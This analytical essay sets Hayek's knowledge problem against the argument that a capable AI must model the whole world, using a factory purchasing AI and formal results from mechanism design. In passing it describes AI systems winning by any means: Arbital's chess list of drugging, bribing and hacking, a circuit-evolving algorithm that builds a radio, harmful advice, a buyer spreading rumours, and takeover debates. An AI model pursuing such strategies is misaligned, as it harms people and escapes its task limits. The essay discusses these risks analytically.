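# Hayek's knowledge problem as a reply to the claim that capable AI must model the whole world

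## The claim that skill in one domain requires a model of the whole world

The knowledge problem, which Friedrich Hayek wrote about in 1945, is that the facts needed to run an economy well are scattered among millions of people. Hayek thought markets cope because prices convey enough of what each buyer and seller has to know that nobody needs a picture of the whole. In debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some writers argue that a system cannot excel at any real-world task without a model of the world at large, because everything relevant to the task is connected to everything else. This report calls that the *whole-world modeling argument*. The *Hayekian reply* is that prices and other institutions let an agent succeed without such a model.

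The claim that skill in one domain requires a model of the whole world has no canonical statement. It appears mostly as a step in longer arguments about AI risk, and the people who come closest to making it have each published a different part of it.

### An AI that buys materials for a factory

Suppose a company that makes electric motors uses an AI system to do its purchasing. The system has data on warehouse stock, the production schedule and suppliers' quotes, and it orders copper wire, steel and resin. The company judges it by what the materials cost over the year and by how often the production line stops because a part is missing.

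AI researchers call this buyer an *agent*, something that observes and then acts on what it has observed. Its *environment* is the part of the world it observes and acts on, which here consists of the warehouse, the order book and the suppliers' replies. An environment may be much smaller than the world. The line between agent and environment is a simplification. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A computer that sits in the factory and runs on the factory's electricity is not separate in this way.

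A *domain* is a subject matter, or a class of problems, that an agent reasons about. Arbital's *Cognitive domain* gives the example of a robotic car. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, wrote much of its material on AI.) The car's domain is driving legally and safely in a city. The component that plots its route may work in a far narrower domain, finding paths with a low total weight through a network of weighted links. That component can do its job without any concept of a pedestrian. The factory buyer's domain is purchasing, and people disagree about how much of the world that includes.

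A *world model* is anything inside an agent that lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The buyer's can be a small table (order from this supplier, expect delivery in nine days) or an elaborate simulation of the copper market. Finally, *outcome-steering* means choosing actions by their predicted effects to bring about a particular result. A buyer steers when it compares forty possible order plans, predicts the year's cost under each and picks the cheapest. It does little or no steering if it follows a rule, such as reordering copper whenever the stock falls below two tonnes.

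### The argument in four lines

What follows is a reconstruction. None of the texts discussed below contains all of it.

1. Real tasks have causal links to much else in the world.
2. The more of those links an agent can predict and use, the better it performs.
3. So top performance at a real task takes a model of nearly everything.
4. So neither the agent's knowledge nor its plans stay within the task.

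(Strictly, only the first two lines are premises and the others are inferences from them.)

The copper market helps explain why people find this claim plausible. Next spring's copper price depends on mine strikes, smelters' power costs, interest rates and housebuilding in China. A buyer that sees a strike coming can stock up before it starts. A rival that also foresees how the government will respond can do better still, but that requires some understanding of the country's politics. This sequence has no natural stopping point, because each further fact about the world is worth a little money to somebody who buys copper.

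Still, even if more links improve performance, it doesn't follow that a capable system will model nearly everything. The extra fact may not help enough to justify learning it, or, as in Hayek's argument, a summary of it may already have reached the buyer in another form. The last inference, from a broad model to broad plans, needs a further assumption. An agent's plans will spread beyond the task only if it steers toward outcomes and has actions available that reach that far. A weather service, for example, has a very broad model of the atmosphere but makes no plans for it.

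The claim matters for AI risk because giving a system a limited job is one of the simpler safety measures. People who would hesitate to build a general superhuman agent may be willing to build a superhuman system for buying copper, because they expect it to know little about them. If the claim is right, that system would also understand its supervisors, the company's computer network and the law, and could make plans involving all of them. If the claim is wrong, or right only in a weak form, a narrow job might limit what a very capable system knows or does.

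### Ways to win a chess game

The best-known text on how tasks connect to the rest of the world is Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished page built around a list of ways to win a game of chess. The list starts with a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent, then moves beyond the board. The player can annoy the opponent, try to make their memory fail, or bribe them with candy or the promise of future wins. The player can also drug or shoot them, switch the pieces while they look away, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Toward the end, the player makes some badly designed circuits act as a radio, connects to the Internet through a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent there that rearranges the universe to look as though the player had won.

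*Rich domain*, a companion page, defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that its best strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search through, and its known mechanics give people no easy way to rule out some event or goal. The page sketches a scale that starts with tic-tac-toe as pure logic, moves through chess and go in the same form, and ends with the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical go, because richness depends less on a game's rules than on whether a player can do things the rules don't cover.

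How far the chess list supports the whole-world modeling argument depends on what one takes the task to be. If the task is to choose strong legal moves, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, excelled at it with no model of anything off the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, accepts this about modern chess programs, noting that a novice cannot foresee the program's moves but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. If the task is to win by any means, every item on the list is an option. The factory's case is similar. "Take the cheapest acceptable quote" is a small task, while "Get this year's copper bill as low as possible" might include persuading an engineer to accept thinner wire, spreading a rumour about a supplier's finances, or lobbying against a tariff.

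Yudkowsky's claim also differs from the four-line argument because it concerns what people can foresee about a superintelligence. The Arbital page makes "almost all" precise by assigning a probability of at least one third to humans being unable to grasp the full range of such a system's possible strategies. It exempts systems whose options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports what one can prove from the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that already understands people, radios and referees will find more ways to win at chess, but it doesn't follow that getting good at chess would have taught it about referees. The whole-world modeling argument needs something like that second claim.

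The same Arbital pages contain two examples that complicate the idea of connection. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but Arbital grants that no AI could plausibly isolate an effect of that pull which it could control. The fact that everything interacts with everything therefore implies very little, because only the links an agent can use matter. In the other example, an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps the ones that score best, was given the task of producing a clock circuit and did so by turning transistors into a radio. Arbital tells the story to show that a task can involve its surroundings in ways people tend not to expect. But an evolutionary algorithm makes no predictions, so this one found and used an outside link without a world model.

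### The model inside a planner

Another argument for the claim is based on what planning involves. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building "tool AI", which, like Google Maps, would work out a good plan, display it, and leave a person to act on it. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the difference is mostly superficial. Whether the system acts or only advises, its builders face the same tasks, including to "build a predictive model of the world".

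Karnofsky wrote his idea out as a few lines of code. The program loops through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from its data, scores each outcome by how well it fits what the user wants, and reports the action with the best score. The prediction step is a world model. The loop around it is outcome-steering, except that a human carries out the final choice.

A program that only gives advice also has reason to predict how people will react, if it scores its advice by what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease at the least cost. The system answers that death is near and certain, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Our buyer would be in the same position if it only recommended orders to a purchasing manager and the company judged it by the year's bill.

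This is a strong case that a planner needs a world model, but a weaker one that the model must cover nearly everything. Yudkowsky is discussing a system that can take on general problems of the form "figure out how to do X", and such a system would need to know about many subjects. But Google Maps, his opponent's example, finds good routes with a road network and some travel times.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do to it, so no fact about the outside world is missing. Yet it took about fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and fifteen more to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. One reading is that skill sometimes depends on computation and insight and hardly at all on broad knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes instead that excellence at something narrow calls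 for general abilities, because a planner would have to do original computer science and write its own code to beat humanity at this one closed puzzle. Both readings seem right to me, since knowing a lot about the world is different from being able to reason about anything.

### How much information a task takes

Whether a top performer needs to know nearly everything is partly a question of quantity, and *Entanglement* tries to treat it that way. The essay appeared unsigned in 2026 on the website of Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight, a project of the Prague researchers Vojta Kovarik and Tomas Gavenciak. It distinguishes *actual entanglement*, the information about the environment that a particular AI receives while it solves a task in a particular way, from *minimum entanglement*, the least information with which any solver could still do the task.

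A humanoid robot that plays chess on someone's behalf takes in video of the whole game and sensations from its own body. A fixed camera would be enough, probably even a black-and-white one. A program with no body would also work, with a person typing in the opponent's moves. One can even reset the program after each turn, so that it receives only the current position. The input can be reduced only so far, since nobody can give good advice about a position without any information about it.

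The minimum knowledge a task requires depends on how well one wants the task done. An exact total of a project's expenses requires the exact amount of every item. If an error of $1,000 is acceptable and there are twenty items or fewer, one can round each item to the nearest hundred dollars. The whole-world modeling argument is about top performance, where the minimum is highest. If a factory would be content with a buyer slightly better than its present staff, that buyer needs to know much less.

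Tasks also differ in how much missing information harms the result. A country, a season and a liking for hiking are enough for decent holiday tips, and further details about the traveller improve them only a little. A tax return, however, is wrong if a single invoice is missing. The essay also gives driving as an example of a task that degrades sharply, because a mistake about the road can be catastrophic, though it hedges on both examples. Purchasing includes both kinds of task. A copper forecast that is 2% off costs the buyer something like 2% of the copper bill at worst, while one wrong digit in a part number results in a crate of useless parts.

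The part number example also shows that a task can degrade sharply when a fact is wrong or missing, even if it draws on a narrow range of facts. The buyer must have every digit right, but there are only a dozen digits. A tax return needs all the invoices and nothing about Chilean mining. The whole-world modeling argument requires a task that both draws on a very wide range of facts and suffers noticeably when any of them is missing.

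None of this is yet a measurement. The essay offers mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, as a candidate definition, with doubts. It also limits what counts as a saving. One cannot fix the question in advance, since a rock with the right answer written on it would then be a perfect solver, and one cannot ask for a table of answers to every possible question, which trades information for an enormous amount of computing. (Nor, it warns, can one simply redraw the boundary between AI and environment.)

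A fuller version on the forum LessWrong, *Entanglement between an AI and its environment*, concedes that many real tasks may have a low minimum, possibly including important ones such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It conjectures that the tasks with the highest stakes have a high minimum, such as speeding up research inside an AI company, curing cancer, and making geopolitical decisions. This is much narrower than a claim about any real-world task, and it leaves purchasing for a factory unclassified.

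### Necessary, advantageous, or a by-product

"Top performance takes a model of nearly everything" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

On the *necessity reading*, no agent could perform at the top level without a broad world model, however its designers built it. One clear counterexample would refute this. Deep Blue is a candidate, but a defender can answer that chess is hardly a real-world task, so the counterexample would have to be something more like purchasing. A better test case comes from *Distances between cognitive domains*, on Yudkowsky's site Arbital: must an AI with superhuman ability at designing cars think about most of what it would take to understand and manipulate human psychology? The site lists this among the questions on which researchers are likely to disagree. Mathematicians have begun to study the question formally.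 In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much acting optimally reveals about the environment.

The *advantage reading* is more modest. A narrow agent could do well, but a broad one does better, which may be enough for broad agents to win out under competition. If a buyer that understands world politics saves the factory 1% more than one that doesn't, the factory will pay for that understanding. The Prague essay observes that actual entanglement keeps growing as developers give AI systems longer inputs, web access, lasting memory and connections to email and calendars. That is some evidence that breadth is useful, but developers might also do this because handing over every document is easier than picking out the relevant ones. The advantage must also exceed its costs, including computing and the losses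 from acting on a bad theory of world politics.

On the *by-product reading*, an AI's broad knowledge comes from how it was built, and the task hardly matters. A company that wants an AI buyer today would most likely adapt a general-purpose model, because that is cheaper than building a purchasing system from nothing. Such a model has learned from an enormous body of text, so it has a working knowledge of law, chemistry and human psychology before it buys anything. Arbital frames the underlying disagreement as one about general intelligence. People who think general learning algorithms are the natural route to high performance expect skill in one domain to come with skill in others. People more impressed by chess programs that cannot play go, or by a go program, AlphaGo, that cannot drive a car, expect specialized designs to be more efficient. Current practice favors the first view, at least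 for work that involves language.

A footnote to the LessWrong essay connects this reading to the measure of information. Smarter AI systems seem to need less information to reach a given standard, since prompts can now be much shorter. One explanation in the footnote is that the systems picked up the rest during training. A system that needs little input on the job may therefore still contain a very large model. If purchasing takes only local knowledge, the necessity reading is false, but the by-product reading is unaffected, because a buyer that sees only stock levels and quotes could still retain most of what its training text contained about the kind of people who send the quotes.

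## Hayek's argument and how it answers the claim

The question of whether a buyer can do well on stock levels and quotes alone is similar to one that economists had argued over for a generation before Hayek's 1945 essay. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not work out rationally what to produce, because without private property and markets in materials and machines it would have no prices to calculate with. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planned socialist economy could replicate a market economy, as Albrecht (2023) summarizes their answer in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* Hayek sided with Mises but changed the argument. As David Henderson explains on Econlib, Hayek held that a planning board could not get the information it needed even if everyone under it had good reason to work hard.

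### Two kinds of knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that if a single mind knew every resource, technique and preference in a society, finding the best use for everything would be a matter of logic, and he thinks economists have solved that problem. But no one ever has all those facts. They are spread among many people in pieces, some of which contradict each other. Hayek counts everyone who makes economic decisions as a planner, so the dispute is only about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately. He thinks the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know.

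That depends in turn on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and Hayek grants that a committee of well-chosen experts might command the best of it, though someone still has to choose the experts. He contrasts this with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Another person may know of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could keep a factory running when deliveries stop. Economists now call this *local knowledge*, though Henderson points out that Hayek never used the phrase.

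A central board cannot get this local knowledge just by asking for it. The board receives statistics, and compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other details, any of which may determine the decision. A national total for copper wire would combine reels that jam a factory's winding machine with reels that don't. Timing is another obstacle. Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things change, and that a plant keeps running by making daily adjustments, such as turning to another supplier as soon as one fails to deliver.

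### The price of tin

Hayek calls the person with local knowledge the "man on the spot". This person cannot act well on local knowledge alone, because his decisions have to fit what is going on elsewhere. Hayek grants that almost any event in the world might affect what the man ought to do, but argues that the man does not need to know of those events or trace their effects. It makes no difference to him why buyers want more screws of one size than of another, or why paper bags have become easier to get than canvas ones. He only needs to know how much harder or easier each thing has become to get, compared with the other things he deals with.

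Hayek then supposes that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of tin disappears. The few people who know directly what happened move tin toward the more urgent use, which leaves a gap somewhere else. Other people notice the gap, perhaps without knowing its cause, and fill it from their own sources. Meanwhile the price rises, so everyone who buys tin has a reason to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people already using those begin to economize too. In the end tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, although perhaps only a handful know why. The change spreads without anyone surveying the whole field because each participant's view overlaps with a few others'.

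Hayek compares the producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claims less for the price system than his admirers sometimes do. He says the adjustments are probably never perfect, and he marvels that people "move in the right direction".

### How separate plans come to fit

The tin example starts from an economy in which people's plans already fit together. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, had asked what such a fit means, using housebuilding as his example. Brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials while families save up to buy houses. If the brickmakers prepare for a thousand houses and the families for seven hundred, somebody's plan will fail whatever happens in the outside world. If they all prepare for the same number, everyone may be able to carry on as intended, and Hayek calls this state *equilibrium*. It requires each person to be right about what the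 others will do, but only on the points that matter to that person's own decisions.

He then asks how much knowledge this takes, a question he says economists had ignored. He answers that people need the knowledge they are bound to acquire in trying to carry out their plans. A brickmaker who makes too many bricks will find out when they pile up in the yard. But the brickmaker may never learn other facts, including some that would completely change the plan. Hayek concludes that plans may go on fitting together only because some people have no chance to learn facts that would make them change their plans. He adds that such a state need not be the best one available.

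Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), which describes competition as a way of finding out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Similarly, nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Competition has to discover which things are goods and how scarce they are, though economic theory usually takes both as given. Prices direct people's attention to where a search might be worthwhile. Many of the resulting plans fail, and these failures correct people's expectations.

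If Hayek is right about this, some of what a complete model of the economy would need doesn't exist yet when the planning is done. Albrecht gives the iPhone as an example, since no one could have told a planner about the demand for it beforehand. Hayek also admits in the lecture that where competition is useful, nobody can measure how well it works, because nobody has a list of the facts it should have found. He instead compares societies that use competition with societies that don't.

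### The reply in premises

Hayek wrote about people and planning boards, so the Hayekian reply to an argument about AI has to be a reconstruction. One could put it like this:

1. Almost any event anywhere may bear on what an agent ought to do.
2. Distant events change the agent's best choice mainly by making the things it buys easier or harder to get, or the things it sells more or less wanted.
3. Prices and other institutions carry those changes to the agent, because people who each know part of the story have already acted on it.
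4. The agent can acquire the local knowledge it needs in order to respond.
5. So the agent can do its job well without a model of the distant events.

The first premise is also the first step of the whole-world modeling argument. Hayek accepts it about as fully as Arbital does in saying that most real things "entangle" with many others. The second step is that an agent performs better the more of those links it can predict and use. The Hayekian reply denies this for an agent that already has the price. If the price contains what matters about the strike, knowing about the strike adds nothing, and it no longer follows that top performance requires a model of nearly everything.

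In a hypothetical case, the motor factory could spend $52,000 once on a new winding design that would use 5 fewer tonnes of copper over the coming year. The change would save only $50,000 if copper were $10,000 a tonne, but it would be worth making at $11,000 a tonne, when it would save $55,000. To decide, the buyer needs the copper price and two local facts, the tonnage saved and the cost of the redesign. The buyer doesn't need to know whether miners in Chile have stopped work or builders in China have started.

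But the cause matters if it affects how long the price will last. Suppose the cause is a strike that ends after three months, and copper then falls back to $10,000. The redesign then saves only $51,250, which is less than it cost. Hayek says it does not matter which of two causes made tin scarcer. That seems right for today's purchases but too strong for a decision that takes a year to pay off.

A defender of the reply can point to *futures*, contracts that fix today a price for copper delivered later. Someone who knows about the strike will trade in them, so the buyer can use the futures price as an expected price for next autumn. This works only where such contracts exist. Cosma Shalizi observes in *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* that a standard guarantee of equilibrium requires a contract for every contingency. Everyone would then have to keep track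 of an extraordinary number of prices, and would lose much of the advantage of needing to know only a few. The conditions under which a few prices are enough are a matter for formal economics.

### Signals other than prices

Hayek saw prices as one example among several, including language and the formulas, symbols and rules that people use without understanding them. He also notes that when quoted prices become rigid, other terms of the contract adjust instead. A copper merchant who keeps the list price fixed during a shortage may ask for payment in advance or quote a delivery time of twelve weeks, up from four.

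A *market interface* is the small set of signals and permitted actions, such as prices, orders and contracts, through which an agent deals with the rest of the economy. Here is what the factory's buyer would and would not learn through several parts of this interface.

| Institution | What reaches the buyer | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | How scarce copper is compared with other things | Why it is scarce, and any harm that nobody pays for |
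| Supply contract | What should arrive and when, and what the supplier owes if it doesn't | How the supplier makes it, and from whose materials |
| Product standard | That the wire meets a stated thickness and purity | Every quality that the standard leaves out |
| Credit rating | Roughly how likely a supplier is to default on its debts | The accounts, and the assumptions behind the grade |
| Software interface | Which requests an ordering system accepts and what it returns | The program that handles them |

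The political scientist Henry Farrell objected that the price mechanism destroys knowledge, because traders must first define a standard commodity. The stock example is industrial tomatoes that meet the standard but taste like rubber. In Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), Timothy B. Lee accepts that prices discard knowledge but replies that all large-scale cooperation does so, including the Internet's technical standards. He thinks the important question is whether people can offer a rival standard when the current one discards something they care about. That answer is reasonable for tomatoes, since anyone can taste the difference, but less reassuring when buyers cannot see what is missing. Before 2008, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from American home loans, and investors who relied on the ratings learned what assumptions lay behind them when house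 prices fell.

Programmers independently developed a similar arrangement. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, describe how bugs multiplied as software grew, because one part of a program would alter data that another part relied on. Programmers responded with *encapsulation*, in which each part keeps its data where the others can't read or change it and deals with them only by messages. Miller and Drexler call this a reinvention of property rights. Programmers now work every day on systems "too complex for anyone to understand as a whole", according to a passage on Financial Cryptography (2005).

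Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018), a comment on the economist Ludwig Lachmann, argues that knowing more can even hurt. People need some knowledge of each other's actions to coordinate, but a plan that relies on detailed knowledge works in fewer possible circumstances. If the factory times its orders around a supplier's furnace schedule, the plan fails when the supplier buys a new furnace, while a plan that relies only on the contract still works.

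This helps only where somebody has built a signal. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a software developer who knows that a storage layer keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical compromise, but somebody else in the company would see a privacy problem, and no signal like a price connects the two people. A buyer has the same problem with an *externality*, an effect on others that the price does not include. The price of copper may be an excellent guide to its scarcity without reflecting any harm to the river below the mine.

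### Minds with more capacity

Hayek was arguing about societies of people with limited minds, and a highly capable AI system might not share their limits. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a version of this objection in 2023, when he asked whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners' computing power improved tremendously. Albrecht answers that markets economize on knowledge regardless of computing power, because each participant needs less information.

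Lynne Kiesling gives a different reason in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, from her newsletter Knowledge Problem. She thinks the obstacle for a planner is that nobody can get inside other people's minds, and some of what the planner would look for there doesn't exist until people have to choose. She couldn't say what she would pay for a can of sparkling water without knowing the situation, because it depends on whether she is standing next to a free fountain at an airport or has just walked five miles along a lakefront in the heat.

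These answers concern a planner who wants to replace the market, but the factory's buyer only has to operate inside one. For that purpose, Hayek's argument contains two distinct claims, that no individual *can* have all the relevant knowledge and that no individual *needs* to.

The first claim depends partly on how much one person can know. An AI system that reads every message between a company and its suppliers would hold local knowledge that no human manager could. Hayek conceded in 1968 that a society could produce more if someone gathered all its knowledge in one place and entered it into a computer. He thought the comparison unfair to markets, because nobody knew how to do it. Nobody knows how today either, but a system could collect far more than people can without collecting everything. Drago, who wants AI to build on people's tacit knowledge, notes that current language models capture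 the gist of implicit knowledge but drift toward an average of what is online.

The second claim survives better, because the user of tin can ignore the cause of the shortage however large the user's mind is. Hayek argues that even a single mind with all the data for a small, self-contained economy would not work through every connection each time something changed. It would attach to each resource a number that reflects its importance to the whole plan, then adjust quantities using those numbers. In other words, it would invent something like prices for its own use, because summaries save effort for any mind with limited capacity.

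As thinking gets cheaper, though, it pays to look behind the summary more often. A human buyer won't spend a week studying a mining dispute to save $750, which is what the redesign would lose in the strike case. A system that can do the same study for a dollar probably will. So greater capacity leaves intact the claim that a broad model is unnecessary, and weakens the claim that it isn't worth having. (Whether very capable systems would go on using market prices at all is in dispute in 2026. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that even a superintelligence needs them.)

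### Coordinating and excelling

The whole-world modeling argument is about top performance, but most of the people in Hayek's examples are only doing well enough. As Hayek argued in 1937, people's plans can fit together even when they don't know about better options. The factory and its wire supplier might carry out their plans for ten years without either learning that an aluminium alloy would do the job at half the cost. The factory would then be performing far below the best possible level.

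In the tin example, most participants respond to the price, but a few know of the new demand directly and move tin toward it. If excelling means beating other tin traders, it requires being one of those few, and the price isn't enough for them because it hasn't yet moved. Skilled traders also use prices as evidence of what other people know. Economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi write on VoxEU that useful prices give people an incentive to extract information from them, sometimes in destabilizing ways.

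Still, an advantage over rivals can come from local knowledge. Hayek's shipper beats competitors by knowing which ships are half empty, and can take the price of coal as given. The factory's buyer can do better than the market price alone would allow by learning about distant causes before others do, or by knowing the factory's own machines, suppliers and substitutes unusually well. The argument for whole-world modeling requires the first to matter a great deal among the strongest competitors. I expect it does for someone who trades copper for a living, and much less for someone who buys it to make motors, but this is a factual question that Hayek's essay can't settle.

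The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, warns against relying too much on the second route. He thinks Hayek's case for decentralized planning remains unrefuted, but he rejects an undercurrent in Hayek suggesting that intuition and knowledge of special circumstances will beat formal methods. In his view, local knowledge "has to compete every inch of the way" with other forms. His examples are chess, where computers overtook the best players' sense of position; financial trading, where fast machines eliminated the price gaps that traders used to exploit by feel; and baseball, where managers came to judge players by calculation as well as by eye. He says that governments' failure to plan an economy is no reason to expect a firm to fail at planning its own affairs systematically.

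This is a fair criticism of how people use Hayek, but it is a less serious problem for the Hayekian reply than it first appears. The reply requires an agent's knowledge to be narrow, but not necessarily intuitive. A program that spots a gap between the copper price in London and in New York uses formal methods and knows almost nothing about copper. Epstein's remark that computers will help traders work out other parties' strategic responses is a bigger problem, because predicting opponents requires a model of them. A trader with such a model is close to the kind of buyer that the whole-world modeling argument predicts.

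### Hayek in arguments about AI

No one seems to have made the full Hayekian reply to the claim that capable AI must model the whole world. Miller and Drexler came closest, long before the current debate. They proposed that programs should trade computing resources with each other, and that a program need only make sure that its product sells for more than its inputs cost. Market prices would summarize the rest of the system for it. They cautioned that the success of human markets doesn't prove that simple programs could take part in markets.

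Later discussions are mostly about other questions. A newcomer to LessWrong asked in an open thread whether anyone had engaged deeply with Hayek's 1945 essay in relation to AI alignment, with an interest in governance and control structures. In an older exchange on the forum, a commenter argued that planning fails when a system is too large for human cognition, and that a self-improving AI is a potential threat because it could manage larger systems than people can. Adam Thierer, in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (2026), uses Hayek to oppose central regulation of AI. His argument concerns what governments can know and has no bearing on what an AI system must model.

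The most prominent use of Hayek against fears of AI is Dean Ball's essay *2023*, published in 2026 after he had been a White House adviser on AI. Ball points out that some of the knowledge at the chipmaker TSMC is nowhere on the Internet, and that no single employee has all of it. He calls this a restatement of Hayek's knowledge problem, and it is one of his reasons for doubting that even a superintelligent system could take over the world. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a post on LessWrong, replies that such a system wouldn't have to know everything, only to be better than people.

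Ball's argument and the Hayekian reply both start from Hayek but reach different conclusions. Ball reasons from what an AI system cannot know to what it cannot do. If the Hayekian reply is right, a system can do a great deal without the knowledge, because it can buy the result. It doesn't need TSMC's secrets to order TSMC's chips. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a robotic driver that runs a hedge fund and uses the money to hire a human to drive the car, so the robot could get its passengers home without knowing how to steer.

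## Economic theory on when prices carry enough information

Economists have worked out fairly exactly when prices carry what an agent needs to know about everyone else. The simplest case takes only arithmetic.

### Three suppliers and one price

Suppose the motor factory needs 60 spools of wire a week and can get them from three suppliers, A, B and C. Making q spools costs a supplier q²/(2k) dollars, where k measures how productive its plant is. k is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. After q spools, the next one costs about q/k dollars, so each spool costs more than the one before.

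The factory offers $10 a spool. Each supplier adds spools until the next one would cost more than $10, which happens at ten times its own k. So A makes 10, B makes 20 and C makes 30, for a total of 60. When a machine breaks down at C, C's k falls to 1. The three suppliers now offer only 40 spools at $10, and the price has to reach $15 before they offer 60 again.

| Supplier | k before | Spools at $10 | Cost | k after | Spools at $15 | Cost | Cost after the breakdown under the old plan |
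|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | $50 | 1 | 15 | $112.50 | $50 |
| B | 2 | 20 | $100 | 2 | 30 | $225 | $100 |
| C | 3 | 30 | $150 | 1 | 15 | $112.50 | $450 |
| Total | | 60 | $300 | | 60 | $450 | $600 |

Dividing the 60 spools by a common price gives the lowest total cost, both before and after the breakdown, because the next spool then costs every supplier the same. Whenever those costs differ, moving a spool from the expensive supplier to the cheap one saves money. Under the old plan, C's thirtieth spool would have cost $29.50 after the breakdown, while A could have made one more for $10.50.

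A went from 10 spools to 15 although nothing in its own plant had changed. It used the price and its own k, and like the users of tin in Hayek's example, it did not need to know what had happened elsewhere. Knowing would not have helped, because A's profit on q spools is 15q − q²/2, which is highest at 15 spools, and the formula includes no facts about C. This is about as strong as the Hayekian reply gets, and it depends on assumptions that often fail in real markets.

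### Groping for the price

Someone still has to find the $15 price. In the textbook story, an auctioneer announces a price, adds up the offers to buy and sell at that price, and raises it if there is a shortage or lowers it if there is a glut. Economists call this *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

The factory can act as the auctioneer. Suppose it raises the price by 10 cents for every missing spool. At $10 it is 20 spools short, so it raises the price to $12. There it is 12 short, so it raises the price to $13.20, then $13.92. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, and after ten rounds the price is three cents below $15. The factory never learns any supplier's k. But if it raises the price by 50 cents per missing spool, it jumps from $10 to $20, has 20 spools too many, drops back to $10, and repeats this forever. With a larger step, the swings grow. So whoever runs the process needs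 either small steps or a rough idea of how strongly suppliers respond. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, notes that such processes converge very quickly in some settings, but that nobody can guarantee this in general.

A planner could skip the price adjustment by asking each supplier for its k and dividing 60 by the total. That takes three numbers, fewer than the adjustment uses. Three are enough only because a single number describes each supplier's whole cost curve. If the curves could bend anywhere, each supplier would have to send its entire curve.

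Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who first turned Hayek's question into mathematics, observed that central planning needs much larger messages than a price system but ends after two exchanges, while finding prices by trial and error may take a long time. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) calculates how large the difference in messages can be. In one setting, there are as many goods as buyers, and each buyer wants any one good from a private list. Suppose a million buyers each send a planner a single 100-bit message, following a fixed rule. The paper's bound implies that the planner cannot guarantee even a thousandth of the matches that a fully informed planner could make.

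The buyers do far better if they bid in rounds. All prices start at zero. In each round, every unmatched buyer names a good that is most profitable to it at current prices, and the price of every good named goes up a little. If buyers choose among equally good options with a suitable kind of randomness, the expected result comes as close as one likes to the best possible, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of buyers. Bidding works because each buyer needs to find a good on its list that few others want, which depends on everybody else's lists. A buyer doesn't know which goods those are when it sends its first message, but it can learn this from the prices after some bidding.

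Dobzinski and colleagues leave out planners of the kind Lange and Lerner proposed, who also exchange messages with producers repeatedly, because such planners can essentially simulate a market. So the advantage comes from repeatedly exchanging short messages, regardless of who owns the plants.

### How few numbers are enough

Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (in 1974) and James Jordan (in 1982) asked how little information any system could work with. *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin 2015) gives a version of their results for people trading goods in fixed supply. The aim is a *Pareto efficient* allocation, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

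In a market with r goods, each person reports r − 1 numbers, the amounts they want to trade. (The last amount follows from the others because a person's purchases have to balance their sales.) Each person also has to know r − 1 prices, since only the ratios between prices matter. The theorem is that any system that always reaches an efficient allocation requires people to report and know at least this much. Jordan proved that the market is the only such system that needs no more than this minimum, provided nobody may end up worse off than they started.

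Segal finds that an economy with N people and L goods needs at least N × (L − 1) numbers in total, so three people trading four goods need nine. A full description of their tastes would take infinitely many, because it would have to cover every possible combination of goods.

To argue that nine is the minimum, he first shows that any message that proves an allocation efficient while revealing as little as possible amounts to a set of market prices together with the allocation. He then considers people who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. With four goods, three numbers describe each person, so nine describe three people. Anyone who sees the prices and each person's allocation can work out all these shares, so no two different groups of people fit the same message. The possible messages must therefore vary in at least nine dimensions.

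The assumptions matter as much as the result:

- People care only about what they themselves consume, so there are no externalities.
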